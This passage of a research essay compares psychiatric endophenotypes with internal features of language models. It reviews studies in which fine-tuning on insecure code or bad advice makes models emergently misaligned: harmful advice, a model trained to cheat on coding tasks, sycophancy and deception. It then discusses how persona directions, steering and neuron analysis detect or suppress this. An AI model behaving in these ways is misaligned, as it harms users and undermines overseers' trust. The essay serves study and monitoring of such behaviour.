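MR-Egger is a method for detecting such problems. If variants affect the disorder only through the trait, a variant with no effect on the trait should have no effect on the disorder, so a line fitted to the plotted effects should pass through zero. MR-Egger fits the line without forcing it through zero, then tests whether it misses. Watson and colleagues found no sign that it missed, but the estimates for IQ and schizophrenia were no longer significant with this method. That is weak evidence against an effect, because the method is imprecise. Different variants also gave very different estimates, as they would if they affected the disorder by several routes. Watson and colleagues advise against interpreting the results as strictly causal.

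MR-Egger also cannot reliably detect the kind of sharing that Kendler and Neale drew as a forked chain. A variant that acts before the fork changes both the trait and the disorder. If most of the variants act there, those with larger effects on the trait will also have larger effects on the disorder, just as they would if the trait were a cause. The analysis will then tend to find an effect in both directions, as studies of schizophrenia have for both IQ and brain size. Researchers avoided this problem with the LIPG variant because they knew what the gene did and could check that other risk factors were unchanged. Psychiatry has no comparable variant for working memory or surface area.

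Genetic data on education give another reason to doubt that low cognitive ability is a major cause of schizophrenia. Variants for IQ and for years of schooling overlap heavily, with a genetic correlation of about 0.7, so if low cognitive ability were a major cause, variants for less schooling should also raise the risk. Yet Watson and colleagues found a genetic correlation of only 0.01 between schooling and schizophrenia. When they separated the genetic risk specific to schizophrenia from the risk it shares with bipolar disorder, the specific part was associated with slightly less education (−0.06) and the shared part with slightly more (0.11). At least some of the risk variants must act through something other than cognitive ability.

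An effect of depression on cognitive ability is easier to believe, since depression is far more common. *Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect reveals shared genetic architecture* (2026) found that genetic risk for depression was associated with lower cognitive ability in every method it used, including one that allows for shared upstream causes. If that is right, poor cognition in people with depression is at least partly caused by the disorder.

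### Uses of a marker that is not a cause

People whose HDL cholesterol is a standard deviation above average have roughly 38% lower odds of a heart attack, so doctors can use HDL to estimate risk whether or not it protects the arteries. Similarly, a liability indicator can be useful in psychiatry even if it doesn't cause the disorder.

An indicator's usefulness depends on how strongly it correlates with liability to the disorder. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.3 with liability to a disorder that affects 1% of people. The tenth of the population with the worst scores would have a risk of about 3% and would include about 30% of future patients. This is far too weak to predict what will happen to an individual, since about 97 in every 100 high scorers would not develop the disorder. Kendler and Neale point out that two indicators can predict better together if each reflects a different set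 of risk genes. If they reflect the same genes, the second adds little except by reducing measurement error.

Such a marker can also make prevention trials cheaper. If researchers recruit people with a 3% risk instead of a 1% risk, three times as many participants will fall ill without treatment, and the trial will need roughly a third as many people. The trial must still count how many fall ill, because a treatment may improve the marker without changing the risk, as dalcetrapib did. Kendler and Neale therefore recommend directing treatment at the underlying liability when a marker only indicates risk.

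Repeated measurements of an indicator can show when development begins to differ and whether the difference lasts. Chou and colleagues describe earlier research that found a smaller cortical surface area in children with ADHD than in other children, but no such difference in adolescents or adults. A study that scanned only adults would have missed the childhood difference. Researchers can also measure a trait before and after people fall ill, as Kendler and colleagues did with neuroticism, to separate what was already present from what the illness added. Kendler and Neale suggest extending the approach to environmental causes. If a drug taken during pregnancy leaves a visible mark on the child's brain, that mark could help researchers identify which substances lead to behavioural problems years later.

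## Internal features linked to misaligned behaviour in language models

Language models can misbehave in many ways, and many kinds of training can cause it. Some AI researchers hope that a measurement taken inside a model could track its tendency to misbehave more simply than its behaviour does, much like the hope behind endophenotypes. Since 2025, several groups have found internal features that track this tendency, and turning some of them up or down changes the model's behaviour. Researchers know much less about whether these features have fewer causes than the misbehaviour.

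### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. The list passes through dozens of layers, each of which adds something to it, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token.

An internal feature is a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token, that tracks a concept or tendency. The pattern is often a single direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the token's list of activations. To get a feature's reading for a token, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. If a token had only two activations, 2 and 1, and the direction were 0.6 and 0.8, the reading would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is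 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations over many harmful answers and subtract the average over harmless ones. Another way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them.

Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs, or by removing the direction altogether. To remove it, they multiply the direction by the reading and subtract the result from the activations. In the example, this leaves activations of 0.8 and −0.6, which give a reading of zero. Steering tests cause and effect directly, which psychiatrists can rarely do with an endophenotype.

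Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, in some cases telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers usually test for this by asking a model a few open-ended questions and having another model score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that are coherent but score below 30.

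### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on nine kinds of bad data: insecure code, and wrong answers in eight areas that included health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning increased their activation on 44 test prompts and kept the top 1,000. Finally, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

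The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Among the models the researchers examined, the change in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Because these characters also behave badly in other ways, the model does too.

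The toxic persona feature was more sensitive than the behavioural test. Its activity rose clearly when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

But the toxic persona feature does not account for all of the behaviour. Steering with it made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Obviously wrong advice tended to raise features related to sarcasm, and subtly wrong advice raised one related to understatement. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models.

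The steering results have held up in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the procedure in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers produced misalignment rates of 17–35%. They then steered the aligned models with each of 126 features chosen by their descriptions. Steering with one feature, which is active on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, produced a misalignment rate of 62% in the largest model, compared with the 35% from fine-tuning. Steering with randomly chosen features almost never caused coherent misalignment.

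Of the 126 features, 25 caused misalignment, and the kind of misalignment varied. On the same prompt, the three strongest features in one Gemma model produced megalomaniac declarations, rigid rules about gender and calls for mass mobilisation. The amount by which fine-tuning raised a feature did not predict how well it worked for steering, so a researcher who monitored only the feature that rose most could be watching one with little influence on the behaviour. In two of the models, the features that caused misalignment most strongly did not consistently suppress it in the fine-tuned versions.

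### One direction across several models

In *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction from one misaligned model by subtracting averages, and found that removing it also reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the directions Soligo and colleagues extracted from different fine-tunes mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

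In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested whether emergently misaligned models share internal components. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, by how far each pushed the activations towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. All the top heads lay in the same six layers, but three sets of five heads drawn at random from the 96 in those layers would share only about 0.01 heads on average. The overlap is too large to be chance, though some overlap is unsurprising in three copies of one model.

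Switching each model's top five heads back to their original state reduced misalignment a good deal.

| Fine-tuning data | Misalignment rate | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts. In the medical model, more than half of the misalignment remained, so other parts of the network must contribute to it.

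All three datasets consist of bad advice in the same question-and-answer format. Li and colleagues found that, in larger Olmo and Qwen models, the common direction often does not extend to other formats.

| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine similarity of the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
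| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the unpopular tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice produces nearly the same internal direction as fine-tuning on a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, though the two subjects have little in common. Rewriting the same content as code weakens or removes the similarity, so the direction must partly reflect the format of the training data. In the Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice, removing that model's own direction reduced the misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This result comes from one pair of models with a low starting rate, but it shows that a direction whose removal helps in one model can do harm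 when removed from another.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found that format matters. Misalignment spreads more evenly across subjects than across types of task. For instance, when acting as tutors in any subject, models fine-tuned on bad tutoring misbehaved more than models fine-tuned on bad critiques.

Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning affects answers to some prompts much more than others. Answers after fine-tuning tended to be more harmful when the prompt's activations before fine-tuning were closer to those of the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, but it was calculated on averages of up to 20 prompts, which usually correlate more strongly than individual prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict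 alignment scores after it.

Li and colleagues take the distance pattern as evidence against the idea that the model adopts a general evil persona. Models merely told to act evil showed almost no such pattern on average, with a mean correlation of −0.08. But the correlations ranged from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another, so the contrast is less clear than it looks.

The evidence for a common direction is weaker still across model families. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested directions across four families, with random directions as a control, and found that a direction from one family could work in another without the reverse being true. How badly a model behaved was also a poor predictor of how well its direction transferred.

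Abrupt turns in the path of a model's weights during training have not held up well as a sign of misalignment, although earlier work had reported them in models that were becoming misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. They saw an abrupt turn only in the first phase, and such turns did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour. The model also seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist further bad training. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched their lengths, the model became misaligned again.

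### Persona vectors

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they prompted a model to show a trait, prompted it again to suppress the trait, and took the difference in activations. They did this for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). They could use the vectors to predict how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's character, and could control the change by steering with them.

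*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) classified the answers used to extract the evil vector into four kinds: harm as a means to an end, out of wounded pride, or in the name of an ideal, and cruelty for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare, and cruelty for pleasure became more common early in the vector's development. The evil vector is therefore an average over particular kinds of evil, and a model that did harm for idealistic reasons might score lower on it.

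Different directions can also have similar effects. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, had little in common with a vector made specifically to reduce sycophancy. Yet the best of them reduced sycophancy 68% as much as that vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. The paper cautions that different directions may still work through the same mechanism, because later layers could turn them into the same thing.

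*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that a vector taken from a related fine-tuned model can work when the usual extraction method fails. Failing to find a vector for a trait is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the trait. The paper leaves open whether a whole set of persona vectors transfers to other models or still works after fine-tuning.

Research on refusal has followed a similar course. A 2024 paper reported that a single direction determines whether a model refuses a harmful request, but *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several independent directions.

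### What a misalignment rate leaves out

An internal feature can be simpler than misaligned behaviour only if that behaviour is reasonably well defined. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They used 3,202 test items and left out those on the same subject as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. The behaviours could still share a common component, since all eight could rise together in different proportions, but a single feature that predicts the overall rate would miss these differences.

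The misalignment rate is also a noisy measure. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in several ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model did the scoring and whether answers exactly at the cut-off counted. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but odd data and found misalignment rates of 5.9% after training on unpopular tastes and 4.5% after toilet humour. A low rate may therefore reflect almost any kind of unusual training data.

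Readings of a model's internal features can also be wrong. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing deception detectors on honest text that resembled deception, such as open sarcasm or an actor reciting a lie, and the detectors often labelled it deceptive. Gupta and colleagues also note that the best direction for predicting a behaviour may differ from the best one for steering it, as Vetter and colleagues' results suggest.

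### Individual neurons

Two groups argued in late 2026 that a model's own neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had believed. A neuron is a single unit within a layer that computes one number from the current activations, multiplies a fixed direction by that number, and adds the result back to the activations. Researchers had largely given up on studying neurons one at a time because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders were a way to separate those concepts.

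Cammarata disputes this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, and calls the view a working hypothesis. In one early image model, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret, and the field had taken this as evidence of superposition. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job if we count positive and negative activity separately.

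Evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the activations rather than what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For instance, one neuron is active for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and it adds "John" in both cases.

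Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as safety tools in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of emergently misaligned models with those of the original models, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. This conclusion agrees with OpenAI's account of characters learned in the original training.

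Even if individual neurons are easy to interpret, a model can need a great many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter for any one token. A blog post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested this in 23 open models by counting how many neurons each needed per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Geneticists could be in the same position, since learning exactly what each of the thousands of schizophrenia variants does would not make the disorder any less polygenic.

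### One number with many causes

A feature can be simple because researchers can read it as one number, or because it has few causes. The first does not imply the second. The gain of smooth pursuit eye movements, for example, is one number with many genetic causes. The misalignment rate is also one number, so being readable as one number does not distinguish a feature from the behaviour.

The causes of a feature are the training examples that shaped it and the weights through which they acted. Write *r* for a feature's average reading. At each step *t*, training changes the weights by a small amount, −η∇ℓ*ₜ*, where ℓ*ₜ* is the model's error on one example, ∇ gives the rate at which a quantity changes with each weight, and η is the size of the step. Over the whole run, the reading changes by approximately

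Δ*r* ≈ −η Σ*ₜ* ∇*r* · ∇ℓ*ₜ*.

Each example contributes one term, which is a sum over all the trainable weights. If 6,000 examples contributed equally, each would account for less than 0.02% of the rise.

The change in the weights that causes misalignment can also be very small. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by adding a rank-1 adapter to a single weight matrix. Such an adapter can change the matrix's output only along one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. Training the adapter may still have taken thousands of examples, and ordinary training may not produce such a small change.

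Training on many kinds of data can make the same feature more active. In the OpenAI study, the toxic persona feature was more active in all the misaligned models, whether they were trained on insecure code or on wrong answers in any of the eight other areas. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Fiction may be another source, since several of the ten OpenAI features are most active on fictional text.

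Vetter and colleagues traced 23 features that cause misalignment back to text more directly, by searching a million web pages for those that activated the features most strongly. Some features were activated mainly by pages about villains and stories of domination, including descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. Others, such as those for sarcasm, were activated by pages on so many subjects that no topic made up more than 10% of the top results. The models' original training data is not public, so the search used a substitute. The search also cannot show which pages formed a feature.

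Raising a feature is not always enough to produce misaligned behaviour. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 pages for each feature raised 21 of the 23 features, but human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment, even when the researchers tidied them into questions and answers. The highest misalignment rate from these pages was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When another model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Similar material based on random pages gave a rate of 4.0% in the same model.

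These results give no sign that the features have fewer causes than misalignment does. Every kind of data that made GPT-4o misaligned in the OpenAI experiments also raised the toxic persona feature, and so did some training that left the misalignment score at zero. The feature's early response to 5% bad data is an advantage in measurement, just as cotinine is a better measure of smoking than a count of cigarettes. A misalignment rate counts only answers that fall below a cut-off, so it can stay at zero while the model's tendencies shift.

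Nobody has estimated how many kinds of training data affect any of these features, or how unequal their effects are. Without an equivalent of the polygenicity estimates for schizophrenia and brain volume, researchers can't tell whether a feature has a tenth as many causes as the behaviour or just as many.

AI researchers could test how many kinds of training data affect an internal feature, because unlike geneticists they can assign the causes at random. Suppose they divided training data into 20 kinds and trained many copies of a model, each on a random half of the kinds. If the kinds had equal effects and together explained all the variation in the feature's reading, each would explain 5%. After correcting for 20 tests, the researchers would need about 300 training runs for 80% power to detect each effect. With 1,000 kinds, each would explain 0.1%, and they would need about 24,000 runs.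 They could use the same runs to test how many kinds affect the misalignment rate.

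## What the psychiatric record implies for markers inside AI models

The history of endophenotypes suggests how researchers should test a marker inside a language model before relying on it. Applying those lessons to AI is an inference that depends on how well the parts of the two fields match.

### Matching the parts

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a clinical framework for AI models. It compares a model's weights to DNA, and its instructions, memory and hardware to an organism's environment. This comparison is useful for studying why one model behaves differently under different prompts. Training examples are a better counterpart to genes for tracing where a tendency came from. Researchers can include an example in one model's training and leave it out of another's, just as one person carries a genetic variant and another does not. A single weight can't be matched across models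 this way, because weights at the same position in two separately trained models can have different functions.

| In psychiatry | In a language model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic variants | Training examples, acting through the weights | One example's effect can depend on the others and on their order |
| Endophenotype | Internal feature | The model computes the feature while producing the behaviour |
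| Disorder | Misaligned behaviour | Researchers define it with a set of prompts and a cut-off |
| Relatives | Models trained from the same starting weights | The copies can be identical before training |
| Population | All the models researchers want to monitor | There are few model families |

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, provide evidence of the looseness in the first row. They fine-tuned an open model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and its misalignment rate was about 45%. Leaving out a random fifth of the examples barely changed the rate. If each example added a small amount, as variants do in a simple polygenic model, the rate should have fallen noticeably.

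The comparison in the third row is loose because nobody has established what is normal for a model. Jeong at first classified the erratic behaviour of a Mistral model in a simulated economy as a disorder, then withdrew the diagnosis. The simulation put models under severe stress, and Jeong compares the finding to an irregular heartbeat during a treadmill test, which need not indicate heart disease.

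### The five criteria applied to a feature

The criteria for endophenotypes have no standard AI version. A reasonable translation would be:

1. Models with higher readings of the feature misbehave more, in a sample that includes models nobody deliberately made misaligned.
2. Differences in the reading come from training. If many models receive the same prompts, a good share of the variation should lie between models and not between prompts.
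3. The reading is high even when the model is not misbehaving, for instance when it receives a question about cooking.
4. Among models trained from the same starting weights, those with higher readings are the ones that misbehave.
5. Well-behaved copies that had some of the same bad training have higher readings than copies that had none.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes starting a new conversation as a simple check for the second and third criteria. In a 2025 experiment it discusses, GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a questionnaire after reading a story about a traumatic event. The story had not changed the model's weights, so the effect would disappear in a new conversation. A feature that rises only in response to such text does not measure a lasting tendency.

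The third criterion also affects when to measure a feature. A feature that is active while a model writes a harmful answer may only reflect the harmful words the model has already written. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the feature at the end of a harmless prompt, before the answer begins.

Comparing models within a family, as the fourth criterion requires, keeps researchers from mistaking differences in design for signs of trouble. When Jeong scanned three models of similar size, Llama did most of its processing in the first two layers while Gemma spread it evenly, so either would look abnormal if the other were the standard.

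The fifth criterion, which rules out markers that are consequences of being ill, matters less in AI because misbehaving does not change a model's weights. It is still a useful test of whether a feature can reveal bad training before it affects behaviour, as OpenAI's toxic persona feature did.

A feature could meet all five criteria and still have as many causes as the misbehaviour, or play no part in producing it. The psychiatric criteria did not rule out either problem for endophenotypes.

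### Choosing and testing candidate features

The original evidence linking P50 gating to chromosome 15 came from nine families, and the first COMT scans compared very small groups. AI studies often have even fewer independent models. Jeong reports that scans of three base models could predict how instruction tuning would affect their robustness. But the tests used one prompt, about the capital of France, and because each of the three model families had a different outcome, almost any difference between them would seem to predict the result.

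A marker that works in a few selected models therefore needs testing in many others, including ones with different kinds of training data. Li and colleagues found that removing a misalignment direction taken from one model could make another model worse. Paulo and colleagues estimated which training examples contributed most to misalignment. Their estimates transferred partly between model families, but worked best for choosing which examples to remove when training the model they came from.

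The Minnesota group tested 17 measures with one planned analysis and published every null result. This approach would suit features inside AI models even better, because researchers can screen thousands of them. If researchers steer a model with each of 1,000 features that have no effect, score 240 answers per feature, and 5% of answers count as misaligned anyway, the top-scoring feature will still appear to double the rate to about 10%. Vetter and colleagues guarded against this by also steering with randomly chosen features. Retesting the top-scoring features on new prompts would be a further safeguard.

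In a 2026 position paper, Gupta and colleagues note that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 prompts, and some fewer than 10. They ask researchers to use enough prompts to support their claims, check the scoring against human judgement, test other explanations and report interventions that fail. The Minnesota example suggests that researchers should also fix the models, layers, prompts and cut-offs in advance and publish the result for every candidate feature.

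This research is particularly weak at ruling out other explanations. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. Most compared the machine with an identical copy that had not had the same experience, but none ruled out the possibility that the machine was only extrapolating from descriptions of people in its training text.

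### Closeness to the mechanism and proof of cause

An internal feature is closer to the mechanism than a model's answers are, but it can still have many causes, as blood urate levels can.

The evidence suggests that misaligned behaviour has many causes of unequal size. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of training examples they estimated to be most influential, the misalignment rate fell from 45% to about 40%. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. They also ranked the data by estimated influence and trained models on separate tenths. Misalignment tended to rise with estimated influence across the whole range, so a few especially harmful examples could not explain the result. It is still unknown whether a feature depends on fewer examples than the behaviour does.

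A feature can also predict misbehaviour without causing it, just as a liability indicator predicts a disorder without causing it. How much this matters depends on how researchers use the feature. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does (behavioural), what its behaviour leads to (functional), and why the behaviour happens (causal-mechanistic). They consider behavioural evidence enough to justify monitoring, but want causal-mechanistic evidence for safety arguments that must hold in new conditions.

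By the same reasoning, a reading that only predicts misbehaviour could help developers decide which models to examine more closely, but it would not justify training a model to lower the reading. Such training could improve the marker without reducing the risk, as dalcetrapib did.

Gupta and colleagues also discuss the objection that catastrophic risks may require action before the evidence is strong. They reply that people can act on uncertain evidence as long as they describe it as uncertain. The large alpha-7 trials, which did not report P50 gating, suggest that developers who act on an unproven marker should also keep measuring both the marker and the behaviour, so that they can learn from a failure.

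### Experiments that psychiatrists cannot run

Kendler and Neale call it "devilishly difficult" to distinguish a causal intermediate from a liability indicator in humans. In a language model, researchers can try to distinguish them by experiment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes one attempt, on a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own persona direction cut the misalignment rate from about 21% to about 10%. Removing a random direction, matched for its effect on coherence, left the rate near 22%.

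This resembles partial mediation, but the remaining 10% could also mean that the removal was incomplete. The result comes from the layers where removal worked best, so it may slightly overstate the typical effect.

AI researchers can also keep an exact copy of a model from before its training. Schulz and Scheuber compare this to being able to go back and examine a patient before the illness began. If the trained model and the earlier copy differ consistently over repeated runs under the same conditions, the training caused the difference.

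Internal readings are also far more repeatable than the P50 ratio, because the same weights and text give essentially the same activations every time. Behaviour is harder to measure. Li and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between human and AI ratings of how evil answers were.

If the human scores were perfectly accurate, a cause would explain only 36% as much of the variance in the AI scores (0.6 squared) as in the behaviour itself, so detecting it in the AI scores would take nearly three times as many models. A feature could therefore seem to have simpler causes than the behaviour only because researchers measure it better. Averaging scores over many answers reduces the problem, unless the scoring model consistently makes the same mistakes.

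### Side effects and artificial routes

Steering usually changes more than the intended behavior. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of side effects in two Gemma models. Side effects generally grew as steering became more effective, and no method of steering activations gave a clearly better trade-off than an instruction in the prompt.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures side effects by steering a model towards one behaviour at increasing strengths and scoring the others. The slope of each score shows how strongly steering one behaviour changes another. These side effects are a counterpart to pleiotropy, and they complicate causal tests. If removing a feature also makes a model's answers vague, misalignment may fall for that reason alone. A random direction is a fair control only if removing it damages the answers about as much.

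Steering can also produce a behaviour by a route that training does not normally take. Schulz and Scheuber cite Connell's 1958 report on 42 patients whose amphetamine psychosis was indistinguishable from paranoid schizophrenia. Amphetamine caused the psychosis, but this did not show how schizophrenia normally arises. Likewise, a feature that makes a well-behaved model misaligned may not be what made another model misaligned.

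One way to test whether the feature is necessary for misalignment is to stop it from rising during training and see whether the model becomes misaligned anyway. In a 2025 study cited by Paulo and colleagues, Casademunt and colleagues removed selected concepts during training. The models still learned their narrow task but showed less misaligned behaviour.

### A proposed test

One study could test both whether a feature has fewer causes than misaligned behaviour and whether it helps produce that behaviour. Researchers could use OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, since Paulo and colleagues have already made all three misaligned with bad advice. As in the design outlined earlier, each run would use a random half of 20 kinds of data. The 20 kinds would include bad advice on several subjects, insecure code, harmless but odd opinions and good advice. If they explained only half of the variation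 between runs, rather than all of it as assumed earlier, the researchers would need about 600 runs of each model instead of 300.

They would choose the features in advance, using separate models, and measure them on harmless prompts before the model starts its answer. To measure behaviour, they could start with the 44 prompts Paulo and colleagues used, with ten answers to each, and add prompts in other formats. They should analyse average scores as well as the misalignment rate, which can miss mild changes. They would also need to estimate and correct for measurement error in both the features and the behaviour.

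The effective number of causes is a convenient way to compare the two. If *pᵢ* is the share of the explained variance that comes from data of kind *i*, that number is

*N* = 1 / Σ *pᵢ*².

With 20 equal causes, *N* is 20. If one cause accounts for 70% and the other 19 share the rest equally, *N* is about 2.

To look within each kind of data, the researchers could estimate the influence of individual examples. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, adapt an existing method to estimate how much a training example changes a feature's reading *r*. Up to a scaling factor, the influence is

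−∇*r* · **H**⁻¹∇ℓ,

where ℓ is again the model's error on the example and **H** describes how the error curves as the weights change. Replacing *r* with a measure of behaviour gives the influence on behaviour, so researchers could compare the two for the same examples. They would have to check the estimates by retraining, as Paulo and colleagues did with 12 runs for each comparison.

Finally, the researchers would remove the feature from models that had become misaligned and repeat some of the training while preventing the feature from rising. The results could fall into four patterns.

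| Causes of the feature | Misbehaviour when the feature is removed or blocked | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer than for the behaviour | Falls | The feature could help trace harmful data and is a possible target |
| Far fewer than for the behaviour | Unchanged | The feature is easy to trace but plays no necessary part |
| About as many | Falls | The feature is a possible target but no shortcut to harmful data |
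| About as many | Unchanged | The feature is at best a warning sign |

The third pattern seems most likely, because removing a direction has already reduced misalignment in several models and nothing so far suggests that features have fewer causes than behaviour. But this is a guess, and the pattern may differ between features or between the three models.

Even a clear result would apply mainly to small models that learn misbehaviour from examples. A model that learned to cheat because cheating earned it rewards might depend on different features. Schulz and Scheuber found few studies of states that arise from the consequences of a machine's own actions, so testing such a model would need a separate experiment.
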